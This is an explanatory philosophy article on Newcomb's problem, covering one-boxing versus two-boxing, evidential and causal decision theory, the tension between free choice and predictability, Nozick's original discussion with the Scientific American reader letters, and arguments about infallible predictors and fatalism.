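# Newcomb's Problem and the Conflict between Free Choice and Predictability

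## The two assumptions and the conflict between them

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcomes. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In it, a person must choose between two options after someone with an excellent record of prediction has predicted her choice and acted on that prediction.

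A chooser faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she finds. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody changes the contents afterwards. She knows all of this, but not which forecast the predictor made.

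| | Forecast: one-boxing (opaque box full) | Forecast: two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) states conditions that most versions of the problem leave unstated. After the predictor has filled the boxes, the chooser has plenty of time to think and may change her mind. She cares only about the money from this one round. The predictor has the same probability R of being right about people who take one box and people who take two.

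That last condition requires more than a high overall rate of correct forecasts. Suppose that 90 of every 100 players one-box and that a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. The forecasts are right 90% of the time, but they are wrong about every two-boxer, and each two-boxer receives $1,001,000. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that the philosopher Isaac Levi raised this ambiguity in 1975. "Right 90 percent of the time" can describe how often a forecast comes true, or how often people who act in a given way had a correct forecast. Newcomb's problem requires the second meaning, and "accuracy" means R in that sense.

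Newcomb's problem combines two assumptions. The free-choice idealisation, which decision theorists build into the problems they set, is that every listed option is open to the agent and she alone settles which one she takes. The predictability assumption is that somebody can forecast her choice, with a stated accuracy, before she makes it. Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, sees Newcomb's problem as embodying an apparent incompatibility between free will and full predictability. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) identifies the same tension in game theory, where each player has to anticipate the decisions of others who are also free to choose. Whether the two assumptions are inconsistent depends on how good the predictor is and on what "free" means. The two standard arguments about what to take each rely on a different one of these assumptions.

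### The case for each choice

The argument for two-boxing rests on the dominance principle, which says to choose one act over another if it does better in every state and the acts do not affect which state holds. When the chooser makes her choice, the $1,000,000 is either already there or not. If it is there, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing leaves her $1,000 ahead in either case, so the argument does not use R, and she need not know which case she is in or how likely each one is.

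The dominance principle requires that the acts not affect the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks the fact that studying raises his chance of passing. Two-boxers hold that the choice in Newcomb's problem has no such effect, because the predictor has already made the prediction and set up the boxes.

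The argument for one-boxing uses expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With dollars as the measure of value, and with probabilities that take the act as given, the sums are:

V(one-boxing) = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0 = R × $1,000,000

V(two-boxing) = (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

At R = 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The two are equal when R × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000, or R = 0.5005. Above that figure one-boxing has the higher expected utility, so a predictor only slightly better than chance is enough. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the prizes, and Neal notes that it would rise to 0.55 if the large prize were ten times the small one. Near-perfect accuracy does help in another way, because someone facing a 90% predictor may suspect that she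 is among the 10% it misjudges, which is harder to believe when the predictor is 99.99% accurate.

Both arguments work from the same facts and divide them up differently. Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a column in *Scientific American*, printed a second payoff matrix from Nozick alongside the usual one. Its columns are "he predicts correctly" and "he predicts incorrectly":

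| | Forecast correct | Forecast incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row now beats the other in every column, so neither choice dominates, and the first column has probability R whatever she does. But the first table, in which one choice does dominate, is still an accurate description of the same boxes. Schmidtz and Wright think that the choice between the tables depends on causal structure. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on what the opaque box contains, but only one if they could not rule out an influence.

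### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) generalises the expected-utility calculation above. An agent who follows it chooses the act that she would most welcome learning she had performed, judged by probabilities conditional on that act. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow expresses this as a formula in which the agent sums Pr(S | A) × V(S and A) over all possible states S for each act A, then chooses the act with the largest total. Learning that she has one-boxed is excellent news about the opaque box, since a fraction R of one-boxers find it full. Strictly, the probabilities must be the agent's own, given everything she knows about herself. Neal therefore adds the condition that, given her act, nothing else she knows should change her estimate of the probability that the forecast was right. Otherwise the predictor's record with other people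 would be little evidence about her own case.

Causal decision theory (CDT) came out of attempts in the 1970s to reconcile expected utility with dominance. An agent who follows it chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Gallow's formula uses Pr(S) in place of Pr(S | A), where the states S are causally independent of the act A. Let q be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

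EDT and CDT give different recommendations when an act and an outcome share a cause. The stock example, which Sjölander (2026) uses throughout *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, is a genetic lesion that inclines people to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smokers in such a population would get cancer more often even if smoking were harmless. A follower of EDT compares how well off people who smoke are, on average, with how well off people who don't smoke are, whereas a follower of CDT compares how well off people would be if everyone smoked with how well off they would be if nobody did. Many people who are drawn to one-boxing find it odd to give up a harmless cigarette to avoid being the sort of person who has the lesion, and two-boxers use this comparison to argue against one-boxing.

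Gallow argues that this dispute is distinct from the conflict between freedom and prediction, though some philosophers have equated the two. If a chooser believes she has some way of deciding that the predictor cannot foresee, under EDT she should decide that way and take both boxes. If she believes every way of deciding is foreseeable, under EDT she should take only one. Under CDT she should take both regardless. Her predictability therefore affects EDT's verdict but not CDT's, so settling how predictable people are would not settle which theory is right.

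### Three claims that cannot all be true

Now take a predictor who cannot err. Three claims seem to belong to the story:

1. Both acts are open to the chooser, given everything already settled when she chooses.
2. The contents of the opaque box are already settled, and her act makes no difference to them.
3. The prediction and the act must match.

Claim 3 rules out two cells of the first table. A one-boxer cannot find the opaque box empty, which rules out $0, and a two-boxer cannot find it full, which rules out $1,001,000. By claim 2, the box is now either full or empty. If it is full, then by claim 1 she can take both boxes while everything settled, including the full box, stays as it is. She can therefore get $1,001,000, which contradicts claim 3. If the box is empty, then by claim 1 she can take it alone and get $0, which also contradicts claim 3. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so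 at least one of the three claims is false.

Any two of them are consistent. Without claim 1, a chooser in front of a full box has only one act available, whatever it feels like to her. Without claim 2, the past contents of the box depend on her present act, which most people would regard as backward causation. Fourny proposes weakening both claims instead. On his account, the chooser could have acted otherwise, but not with the past held fixed. If she had taken two boxes, the predictor would have forecast two boxes. This is a backtracking counterfactual, a statement that if the present had been different, the past would have been different too. Fourny adds that it involves no backward causation, just as there is none when two events vary together because of a common cause.

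The word "must" is essential to Claim 3, because a predictor might never make a mistake even though it could have. Some one-boxers say that once the forecast is certain to be right, the choice is only between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Howard Sobel, answers that a one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have done better by taking both boxes. That answer assumes that if she had taken both, the forecast would have been wrong. It therefore holds for a predictor who in fact never errs, but not for one who could not have erred whatever she did, because then she could not have won $1,001,000.

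### When the predictor is only usually right

The contradiction disappears if the predictor's accuracy is only 0.9. If 500 of 1,000 players take one box, 450 of them find $1,000,000 and 50 find nothing. Of the 500 who take both boxes, 450 leave with $1,000 and 50 leave with $1,001,000. All four combinations of choice and prediction occur, so a player can suppose that she is free to make either choice and that her choice doesn't affect what is in the box, without contradicting the predictor's accuracy.

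Something odd remains all the same. If her act were statistically independent of the earlier state of the box, then the chance of a full box would be the same whichever act she performed:

P(full | one-boxing) = P(full | two-boxing)

The predictor's accuracy, R, determines both sides of the equation. The left side is R, because a one-boxer finds a full box when the forecast was correct. The right side is 1 − R, because a two-boxer finds a full box only when the forecast was wrong. The two sides are equal only at R = 0.5, the accuracy of a coin toss. At R = 0.9, they are 0.9 and 0.1. So if a predictor does better than chance, people's choices vary with something that happened before they chose.

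Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, prove the corresponding result from the other direction. Let z be the probability that the chooser one-boxes. When the box is full, the odds of one-boxing to two-boxing are Rz to (1 − R)(1 − z); when it is empty, they are (1 − R)z to R(1 − z). The choice is independent of the forecast only if these odds are equal. For z strictly between 0 and 1, that requires R² = (1 − R)², which is false for any accuracy R above one half. The only exception is a chooser who is certain to take a particular option, because the choice is then the same whatever the forecast.

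From this they conclude that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the chooser sets how likely she is to take each option, and the predictor sets how the forecast depends on her choice. In the two-boxer's game, she sets her probabilities without regard to the forecast, and the predictor sets only how likely each forecast is. "Free will" means something different in each game, each game has its own correct answer, and nobody can play both. They think the assumption of a perfect predictor is a distraction, because the conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy.

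The proof is sound, but the diagnosis is unfair to two-boxers. Neal objects that making the forecast independent of the choice removes the problem's defining feature, that the predictor has some skill. A two-boxer can accept that her act is strong evidence about what is in the box while denying that it affects the contents, just as smoking is evidence of the lesion but does not cause it. The same correction applies to Fourny, who attributes to two-boxers what he calls independent free choice. This requires that earlier facts would have been the same whatever the agent chose, and that her choice is uncorrelated with them, so that P(Q | A) = P(Q) for every act A and every earlier fact Q. The dominance argument needs only the first condition. With a fallible predictor, then, the tension is statistical, and an act can be up to the chooser even if it follows a pattern that someone else has noticed.

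### Three meanings of "free"

How much of a threat that pattern is depends on what freedom requires, and writers on the problem use the word "freedom" in at least three ways. In one sense, an act is free if it was open given the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) describes this as a garden of forking paths, with one past and more than one way forward from it. Claim 1 is about freedom in this sense.

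Freedom in this sense is often thought to conflict with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens later. The standard argument has two premises: if someone acts of her own free will, she could have done otherwise, and if determinism is true, nobody can do otherwise than she does. It follows that if determinism is true, nobody acts of her own free will. This argument resembles the one from the three claims, with the laws of nature in place of the predictor.

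A successful predictor does not prove determinism, though the resemblance has led many readers to think so. A skilled predictor could reach an accuracy of 0.9 in a world with plenty of chance in it. In the remarks that Gardner printed, Nozick adds stranger possibilities, such as an uncaused decision that causes the earlier prediction. Determinism also does not guarantee prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* cites chaotic systems, in which tiny differences at the start grow until no finite observer can keep track of them, and concludes that for predictors inside the world the two ideas are "simply not logically connected at all". Nozick mentions laws that fix every event but that no computation could follow. Both ideas also differ from fatalism, the idea that an event will happen no matter what anyone does. Even if the predictor has foreseen a chooser's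 deliberation, her act still results from it, and other thoughts might have led her to another act.

In a second sense of "free", an act is free if the agent's own deliberation controls it. Compatibilists tend to use the word this way, and they hold that such an act can be free even if it is determined or predictable. Neal uses this everyday sense when he says that players are free to reconsider, and he does not mean that their choices lack causes. Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, likewise argues that people who deliberate can regard themselves as free even though their acts correlate with earlier states. A perfect predictor poses no obvious threat to this kind of freedom, because it may succeed by understanding how the agent reasons.

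Older compatibilists also wanted to keep the phrase "could have done otherwise", and read it as a conditional meaning that a person would have acted differently if she had wanted to. This is true of a perfectly predicted one-boxer, since nothing would have stopped her from taking both boxes if she had wanted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the analysis as a failure because of cases like Danielle's. She is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog, so she is unable to pick up a blond puppy, even though she would if she wanted to. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer also needs to know whether the two boxes would have held $1,001,000 or $1,000 if she had taken both, and the conditional leaves this open even if it is true of her.

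The third meaning comes from model-building and has little to do with psychology. To work out what an act would cause, a modeller treats it as an outside input. In Sjölander's framework, each variable in the model, including the act, has an equation specifying what determines it. The modeller deletes the act's equation, sets the act to a fixed value and recomputes everything downstream, a step known as an intervention. In Newcomb's problem, the intervention sets the choice to one box or two and leaves the forecast unchanged, because the forecast is upstream of the choice. The act is free only in the sense that it has no causes during the calculation. The intervention also removes the act's connection to whatever the predictor observed, so the accuracy R, which describes people choosing in the ordinary way, need not hold for it.

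## Nozick's original case and the first objections from free will

William Newcomb worked at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California. According to *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre*, a French account of the problem's history, he came up with his problem while thinking about the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Newcomb never published his problem. Robert Nozick learned of it in 1963 through a mutual friend, the Princeton physicist and mathematician Martin Kruskal. A Slate article on Nozick's death in 2002 says this happened at a cocktail party. Nozick wrote about the problem in his doctoral dissertation and then in a 1969 paper for a volume honouring the philosopher Carl Hempel, where he admitted that his own attempts to work through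 it did not satisfy him.

Martin Gardner introduced the problem to general readers in July 1973, in his mathematical games column in *Scientific American*. Readers sent so much mail that he asked Nozick to go through it. Nozick read more than 650 pages of letters, and Gardner gave most of his March 1974 column to Nozick's response.

### What Nozick stipulated

Nozick described the predictor by its record and said little about how it works. It has often correctly predicted the chooser's decisions, as well as those of many similar people facing these same boxes, and as far as she knows it has never been wrong about her. She concludes that its prediction this time is almost certainly right. In 1974 Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as God or as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. If the predictor expects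 the chooser to toss a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty.

Nozick also set aside influence backwards in time, though he conceded in 1969 that for some choices it might be the only justification for ignoring the dominance principle. He has to rule out such influence by a separate stipulation, which the chooser has to take on trust. Wolpert and Benford think his wording already excludes it, because he requires only high accuracy, not certainty. But a backward influence could be unreliable, as ordinary causes often are, and the predictor would then usually be right.

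Newcomb posed a puzzle for people who accept backward causation. Suppose the predictor writes an expression for a whole number on a slip of paper and leaves it in the opaque box. The chooser gets $1,000,000 only if the number is prime, and the predictor writes a prime if and only if it forecasts one-boxing. Newcomb thought this was awkward for believers in backward causation because no choice can make a number prime. Nozick answered that they can say the choice affects which number the predictor wrote down without affecting whether that number is prime.

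The word "almost" matters because the three claims contradict each other only if the forecast *must* match the act, and Nozick's chooser has no evidence that it must. A predictor that errs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting 100 forecasts in a row right, so a long unbroken record doesn't show that error is impossible. If error is possible, the contradiction disappears, leaving the weaker worry that an act somebody could predict with near certainty is not really a choice. The word also affected Nozick's own verdict. Schmidtz and Wright report that he found the case for one-boxing compelling if the chooser knows that the predictor is never wrong.

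### The son with two possible fathers

Many letter-writers rejected the dominance argument because they thought dominance applies only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. A full box is much more likely given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so they concluded that the principle did not apply. Nozick had formulated this restriction himself in 1969 and then given it up because of cases like the following.

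A man knows that his father is either S or T, but not which. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes in the mid-thirties. Every child of S inherits the gene for it and will die of it, while T did not carry the gene. According to a well-confirmed theory, the gene also produces a tendency to behave like a scholar, which neither T nor the man's mother had. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic however long he lives.

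Some invented numbers show the parallel with the boxes. Let escaping the disease be worth 100 to him and an academic life 10:

| | S is his father (disease) | T is his father (no disease) |
|---|---|---|
| **Academic** | 10 | 110 |
| **Baseball player** | 0 | 100 |

The academic career is better by 10 in both columns. Now suppose that nine in ten men in his position who become academics are sons of S, and that nine in ten who become baseball players are sons of T. With probabilities that take the act as given, as in the argument for one-boxing, the sums are:

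V(academic) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 110 = 20

V(baseball) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90

Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to reason that the man should therefore play baseball in order not to have the disease. One of the two men is already his father, and joining a team won't change which. If s is the probability he gives to S being his father, the academic career is worth 10 + 100(1 − s) and baseball is worth 100(1 − s), so the academic career is worth 10 more whatever the value of s.

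The man's career is evidence about his father just as smoking is evidence of the lesion, and Nozick concluded that dominance still applies in such cases. Schmidtz and Wright find the same structure in John Calvin's teaching that the devout go to heaven. People have a reason to be devout if devotion earns them a place there. But if God decided beforehand who would be saved, and devotion is only a side effect of being chosen, then someone who gives up a wilder life to get into heaven gains nothing by it.

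In the example, someone who knew the man's genes could guess his career fairly well, but few people would say that this prevents him from choosing it freely.

Nozick did not think that the parallel settled Newcomb's problem. He wrote that anyone who argues from a clear case to a hard one must explain why the hard case is less clear, without thereby giving a reason to decide the two differently. He had also noticed a flaw in the example, which is that *wanting* to be an academic is presumably as good a sign of the gene as becoming one. The man already knows what he wants, so choosing baseball gives him no further evidence that he lacks the gene, and a follower of EDT who takes his own preference into account could go to graduate school. To match the boxes, the tendency would have to appear only in the final decision, even one reached by the wild reasoning. Newcomb's problem meets this condition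 because the predictor forecasts the chooser's final decision, after any second thoughts, including thoughts about the forecast.

Schmidtz and Wright explain the difference in clarity another way. People know how fatherhood works and that careers do not alter it, but they have only Nozick's word that their choice does not alter what is in the boxes, and $1,000,000 is at stake. If the opaque box sat on a distant stage, with someone moving about noisily underneath and a predictor who also worked as a magician, relying on his word would make little sense. But if the chooser were already walking out with the opaque box under her arm, and someone ran up to offer her $1,000 more, nobody would tell her to refuse. Doubt about the setup probably explains much of the appeal of one-boxing, but not all of it, since a follower of EDT who fully accepts that her choice has no influence still takes one box.

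### The letters to *Scientific American*

Nozick sorted the first 148 letters from readers who had tried to resolve the paradox:

| Answer | Letters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 89 | 60% |
| Two-boxing | 37 | 25% |
| The conditions are impossible or inconsistent | 13 | 9% |
| Some form of cheating | 5 | 3% |
| The predictor cannot exist, because supposing that it does leads to a contradiction | 4 | 3% |

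These readers chose to write in, so the shares are a poor guide to what readers in general thought. Of the 126 who picked a side, 89 were one-boxers, and Slate points out that a predictor could have scored better than 70% with this group by forecasting one-boxing every time. That success rate doesn't seem to threaten anyone's freedom, because the predictor knows nothing about the individuals. The objection from free will needs a predictor that can tell one-boxers from two-boxers.

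Many one-boxers wrote that anyone persuaded by the dominance argument would end up with only $1,000, because the predictor would have foreseen it. They took the argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick replied that two-boxers expect to find only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. Robert Heppe of Virginia wrote that the situation is equivalent to one in which the human moves first and openly. If she did move first, her act would affect what went into the box, and everyone would agree that she should take only one. But two-boxers think the order matters, and Heppe needed to show that it doesn't.

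Mohan Kalelkar, a physicist at Columbia University, went further and questioned whether the opaque box is already either full or empty. He noted that in the two-slit experiment it is false to say that the electron went through one slit or the other, and suggested that perhaps the box has no definite contents until someone opens it. Nozick asked what Kalelkar would say if the far side of the box were transparent and somebody had been staring into it for a week. Nozick thought this should make no difference to the choice, yet it makes it hard to maintain that the contents are indefinite. In Slate's version, the chooser's wife is on the far side of the table, where she can see the contents, and whatever she sees, she hopes her husband will take both boxes.

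Almost no two-boxers tried to explain where one-boxers had gone wrong. William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, was an exception. He wrote that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they should compare what a given person would get from each choice. Nozick thought this restated the problem more than it solved it, because the dispute is over which probabilities a given person should use.

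Other readers said their answer would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. They would take both boxes if it came before they started thinking about the problem. If it came later, they would try to settle on one-boxing so that the predictor could detect this, and some hoped to switch to both boxes at the last minute. Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor. A predictor good enough for the story would have foreseen both the last-minute switch and how these readers reason about timing.

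### The objection that the story is inconsistent

Some who rejected the conditions thought them physically impossible. George Fredericks, a physicist at the University of Texas, argued that the predictor would have to know about every light signal due to reach the chooser's eyes before she acted, and could not gather that information without something faster than light. This shows at most that the predictor cannot be certain, since an unforeseen signal might change her mind. Nozick's case does not require certainty, and such a signal is unlikely to change a person's opinion about the boxes.

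Others thought the conditions inconsistent as well. As Nozick reports it, their argument runs as follows:

1. The problem assumes that the chooser makes a genuine choice.
2. Nobody makes a genuine choice without free will.
3. If someone can predict a decision with near certainty, the person deciding lacks free will.
4. So the problem assumes something that its own predictor rules out.

Nozick found this hard to press because "it appears to be the choices that are predicted". He added that predictability and determinism do not imply each other. He also complained that nobody had explained what a free act would be. Some people say it is an uncaused act, but a person would hardly be responsible for something that happened without a cause, so a free act must meet further conditions. He suggested that those conditions might be enough to make an act free, whether or not it had a cause.

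His opening remark is weaker than it looks. An objector can answer that the predictor forecasts only the movement of a hand towards one box or two, and that calling this movement a choice assumes what is in dispute. Sneezes can be forecast too, and they are not choices. The remark works better as a challenge to the objector to explain what a forecast takes away from an act that would otherwise have been a choice.

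The gap between predictability and determinism is not enough for Nozick's purposes. It blocks the argument that prediction implies determinism and determinism rules out freedom, but premise 3 does not mention determinism. His examples of prediction without determinism also fit the problem awkwardly. If an uncaused decision causes the earlier forecast, the choice influences the past, which the problem forbids. If a being sees ahead in a "block universe", in which past, present and future are all equally real, the forecast seems to depend on the later choice in much the same way. The graduate student from another planet, by contrast, has to work forwards from brain states to choices.

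A better defence relies on the word "almost". A forecaster who works forwards needs only a strong tendency for people with certain brain states to make certain choices. The past can make an act very likely and still leave it open, and a forecast based on how the agent deliberates leaves her deliberation in control. Premise 3 is therefore false whether freedom means openness or control. To keep the premise, and so show that the problem is inconsistent, the objector would have to say that an act is free only if nobody could have predicted it with good odds of being right. This would implausibly imply that an honest person who hands in a lost wallet, as all her friends knew she would, does not do so freely.

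Slate reports a sharper form of the objection: how could anyone accurately predict a choice between two equally rational acts? If the reasons balance, knowing how well a person follows reasons does not help predict what she will do. But the reasons rarely feel balanced to the person choosing. Nozick had tried the problem on friends and students, and nearly all found the answer obvious, although they split almost evenly over what it was. A predictor therefore has to find out which act seems obvious to the person choosing, not which act is rational.

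The strongest part of Nozick's reply concerns reasons and causes. C. S. Lewis had argued that nobody can rationally believe in determinism, because if it is true, causes in the brain produce every belief, including that one. Nozick answered that the causes might "go through" reasons. A person might be built so that only good arguments convince him, and his beliefs would then be caused but no less reasonable. Nozick thought the same might hold for action. People do not mind when facts cause their beliefs, so perhaps they should not mind when the fact that one act is better than another causes them to choose it. Someone who predicts such a choice is predicting how a person will respond to reasons.

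He offered this only as a hint, and he saw that it fits people who act correctly much better than people who act wrongly. This limitation matters for Newcomb's problem because one-boxers and two-boxers cannot both be right. An accurate predictor must therefore foresee the choices of many people who are reasoning badly, and the merits of the act cannot have caused their choices. They still act on arguments that they have considered and believe to be good, and that seems enough to make the choice theirs. He also allowed that Lewis's supporters could ask why the determinist takes those reasons to be good, and ask the same about each further answer, and he called this dispute a draw.

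### Votes for free will

Several readers tried to defend free will by describing what they would do with the boxes. Robert Pitkin, the editor of *American Legion Magazine*, imagined a character with a scanner who would never open an empty box, and called this a stunning victory for free will. Nozick asked what would stop the predictor from taking the scanner into account. Nathan Whiting of New York would take both boxes and leave the opaque one unopened. Ralph Goodrich of Colorado would take only the clear box. Richard Miles of California would offer to sell another person, for $10,000, the contents of whatever he was about to choose. All of these responses add an option. This may show independence, but it leaves open whether a person who keeps to the two listed options chooses freely between them.

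The novelist Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes "without hesitation". He described himself as a determinist, but thought that any human being worthy of the name would prefer free will if it could exist. He treated the predictor as God. If God had foreseen his choice and left the opaque box empty, Asimov would at least have given up $1,000,000 for the sake of his own freedom, "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty". If the box was full, he would have the money and also have shown that God is not omniscient. He thought someone who took only the opaque box would get the million and show a willingness to be a slave for it.

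Asimov's answer has little to do with the dominance argument. He values defiance as well as money, so his payoffs differ from those in the original problem. One-boxing would test the predictor just as well, because a one-boxer who finds nothing has also shown that the predictor made a mistake. Nozick noted that nobody wrote in to recommend one-boxing because it either wins $1,000,000 or proves the predictor fallible. Taking both boxes also does not show any independence if the predictor expected it, as Asimov thought it almost certainly would.

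Asimov also assumed that an act God has foreseen is not free. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987) treats the problem as an illustration of theological fatalism, the doctrine that nobody can avoid doing what God has always known they would do. Opponents of that doctrine say that God's knowledge depends on the act, so if the chooser had acted otherwise, God would have known otherwise. If they are right, someone who takes one box does not give up any freedom that Asimov would keep by taking both.

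### What Newcomb, Nozick and Gardner thought

Newcomb was a one-boxer. Gregory Benford, who published several papers with him and often discussed the problem, recalls him asking, "why fight a God-like being?" Nozick's reply to the letters applies to this argument, since two-boxers do not see themselves as fighting anybody. According to Wolpert and Benford, Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor either.

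Nozick began as a lukewarm two-boxer. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, two decision theorists who favoured one-boxing, urged him to join the "millionaires' club". By the 1990s he thought that both arguments deserve some weight. Even resolute two-boxers, he reasoned, would take one box if the clear box held only $1, and almost all one-boxers would take both if it held $900,000, so nobody trusts either argument completely. The one-boxers' switch is doubtful evidence for this, because with $900,000 in the clear box, one-boxing has the higher expected utility only if the predictor's reliability R is above 0.95. Someone who consistently follows EDT would therefore take both boxes when facing a 90% predictor. A two-boxer who switches over $1 does go against their own argument, because two boxes still pay more than one whether the opaque box is full or empty.

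Professional philosophers, unlike Gardner's readers, lean towards taking two boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one. Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem* reports that in Bourget and Chalmers's earlier survey, published in 2014, 292 favoured two boxes and 198 favoured one. Among those who picked a side, about 60% chose two boxes in the earlier survey and about 56% did in 2020. The earlier survey also found weak links between theism and taking one box, and between a physical view of the mind and taking two.

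Gardner's own position was closest to that of the four readers who said that the predictor cannot exist. His reason was the clash between the two principles of choice. *Robert Nozick et le libre arbitre* reports that in a 1986 addendum he compared the predictor to a village barber who shaves all the men, and only the men, who do not shave themselves. Such a barber cannot exist, because he would shave himself if and only if he did not. Gardner concluded that there can also be no being whose predictions interact causally with the events it predicts. His position did not obviously come from a belief that prediction would destroy freedom. In *Mystérium svobodné vůle*, a Czech translation of his essay on free will, he treats free will as another name for self-awareness or consciousness, and a chooser is still conscious even if somebody has foretold the choice.

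The comparison with the barber fails for the predictor Nozick described. The barber's job description contradicts itself, but a predictor that is usually right can fill boxes for 1,000 players without contradiction. The disagreement between dominance and expected utility shows that at least one of them is a bad guide in this case, not that the case is impossible. The two principles also disagree about the man with two possible fathers, and that doesn't make his disease impossible.

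## A predictor that cannot be wrong

Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) left room for the predictor to make a mistake, but many later writers made the predictor perfect. In *Critical Notice* (2001), a review of Sobel's book *Puzzles for the Will*, the philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes two kinds of perfect predictor. An inerrant predictor is always right but could have been wrong, while an infallible one could not have been wrong.

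| Predictor | Record | Could a two-boxer find $1,000,000? |
|---|---|---|
| **Has never erred** | Every forecast so far was right | Yes, and it may happen this time |
| **Will not err (inerrant)** | Every forecast, past and future, is right | Yes, but it never happens |
| **Cannot err (infallible)** | No forecast could be wrong | No |

Only an infallible predictor removes outcomes from the payoff table. If the predictor is merely inerrant, meaning that it never errs but could, nobody ever receives $0 or $1,001,000, but somebody could have, just as a losing lottery ticket could have won. If the chooser knows that the predictor is inerrant, each of these outcomes has probability zero given the act that would lead to it, so both drop out of the EDT calculation. They stay in the CDT calculation because it holds the contents of the box fixed.

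Writers on the problem use these words inconsistently. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped develop CDT in the 1970s, call a predictor "infallible" if it in fact always predicts correctly. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), Arif Ahmed uses the word for a predictor that is certain to be actually correct. Both definitions allow that the predictor could have been wrong. A two-boxer who would take both boxes even with an "infallible" predictor may therefore mean only an inerrant one.

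### The fatalist argument

The philosopher Don Locke argued in 1978 that an infallible predictor leaves the chooser no alternative. Once the predictor has made one forecast, it can no longer make the other. So if the predictor is absolutely infallible, Locke wrote, it is equally impossible for the chooser to make any choice except the predicted one. For a chooser whose forecast was one-boxing, the argument seems to be:

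1. Necessarily, if the predictor forecast one-boxing, she one-boxes.
2. The predictor forecast one-boxing.
3. So, necessarily, she one-boxes.

This version is invalid. Premise 1 means that a forecast of one-boxing and an act of two-boxing cannot occur together, not that one-boxing is necessary in itself. Similarly, it is necessary that if Mary is a widow, she has been married, but it doesn't follow from her being a widow that she had to marry. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", the argument infers □A from □(F → A) and F, but only A follows. According to Fischer, Sobel found ambiguities of this general sort in every version of logical fatalism, the view that trivial truths are enough to show that nobody can do otherwise.

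Locke says that the forecast is now unalterable, which suggests a better argument. The argument assumes that the only courses of events open to the chooser are those that share the actual past. The forecast is part of that past, so every open course of events contains a forecast of one-boxing. By premise 1, every possible course of events with that forecast also contains one-boxing, so she one-boxes in every course of events open to her. This argument is valid, and it uses the contradiction among the three claims to argue against free choice.

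The repaired argument needs an infallible predictor. If the predictor is merely inerrant, meaning that it never errs but could, there is a possible course of events in which it forecasts one-boxing and the chooser takes both boxes, and nothing in the argument shows that she cannot bring this about. Locke also discussed what a chooser should conclude from the predictor's successes. His answer, that she might have some freedom but "it is a freedom I am unlikely to exercise", is about right for an inerrant predictor.

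Even if the predictor is infallible, the argument's conclusion is only that her act was not open given the past, which does not rule out the compatibilist's kind of freedom. The argument also relies on an ambiguous idea of a fixed past. Everyone agrees that she cannot change the past by making it first one way and then another. But the argument needs the stronger claim that she cannot do anything such that, if she did it, the past would have been different.

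### Acting as if the choice were free

Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit accepted the fatalist conclusion in 1972 but still recommended one-boxing. They held that such a predictor would be evidence against the chooser's belief that she can choose either way. The facts would imply that she has no free choice, but she would still have the illusion of one, and "one has to behave as if free choice exists".

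It is odd to advise someone who has no choice. Sobel raised this objection against Fischer, who also thinks one-boxing is rational when the predictor is infallible. Sobel imagined two doors with a prize behind each, and supposed he was certain that exactly one was sealed shut. He thought he could not deliberate about which door to leave by, and could only wonder which one would open and hope for the better prize.

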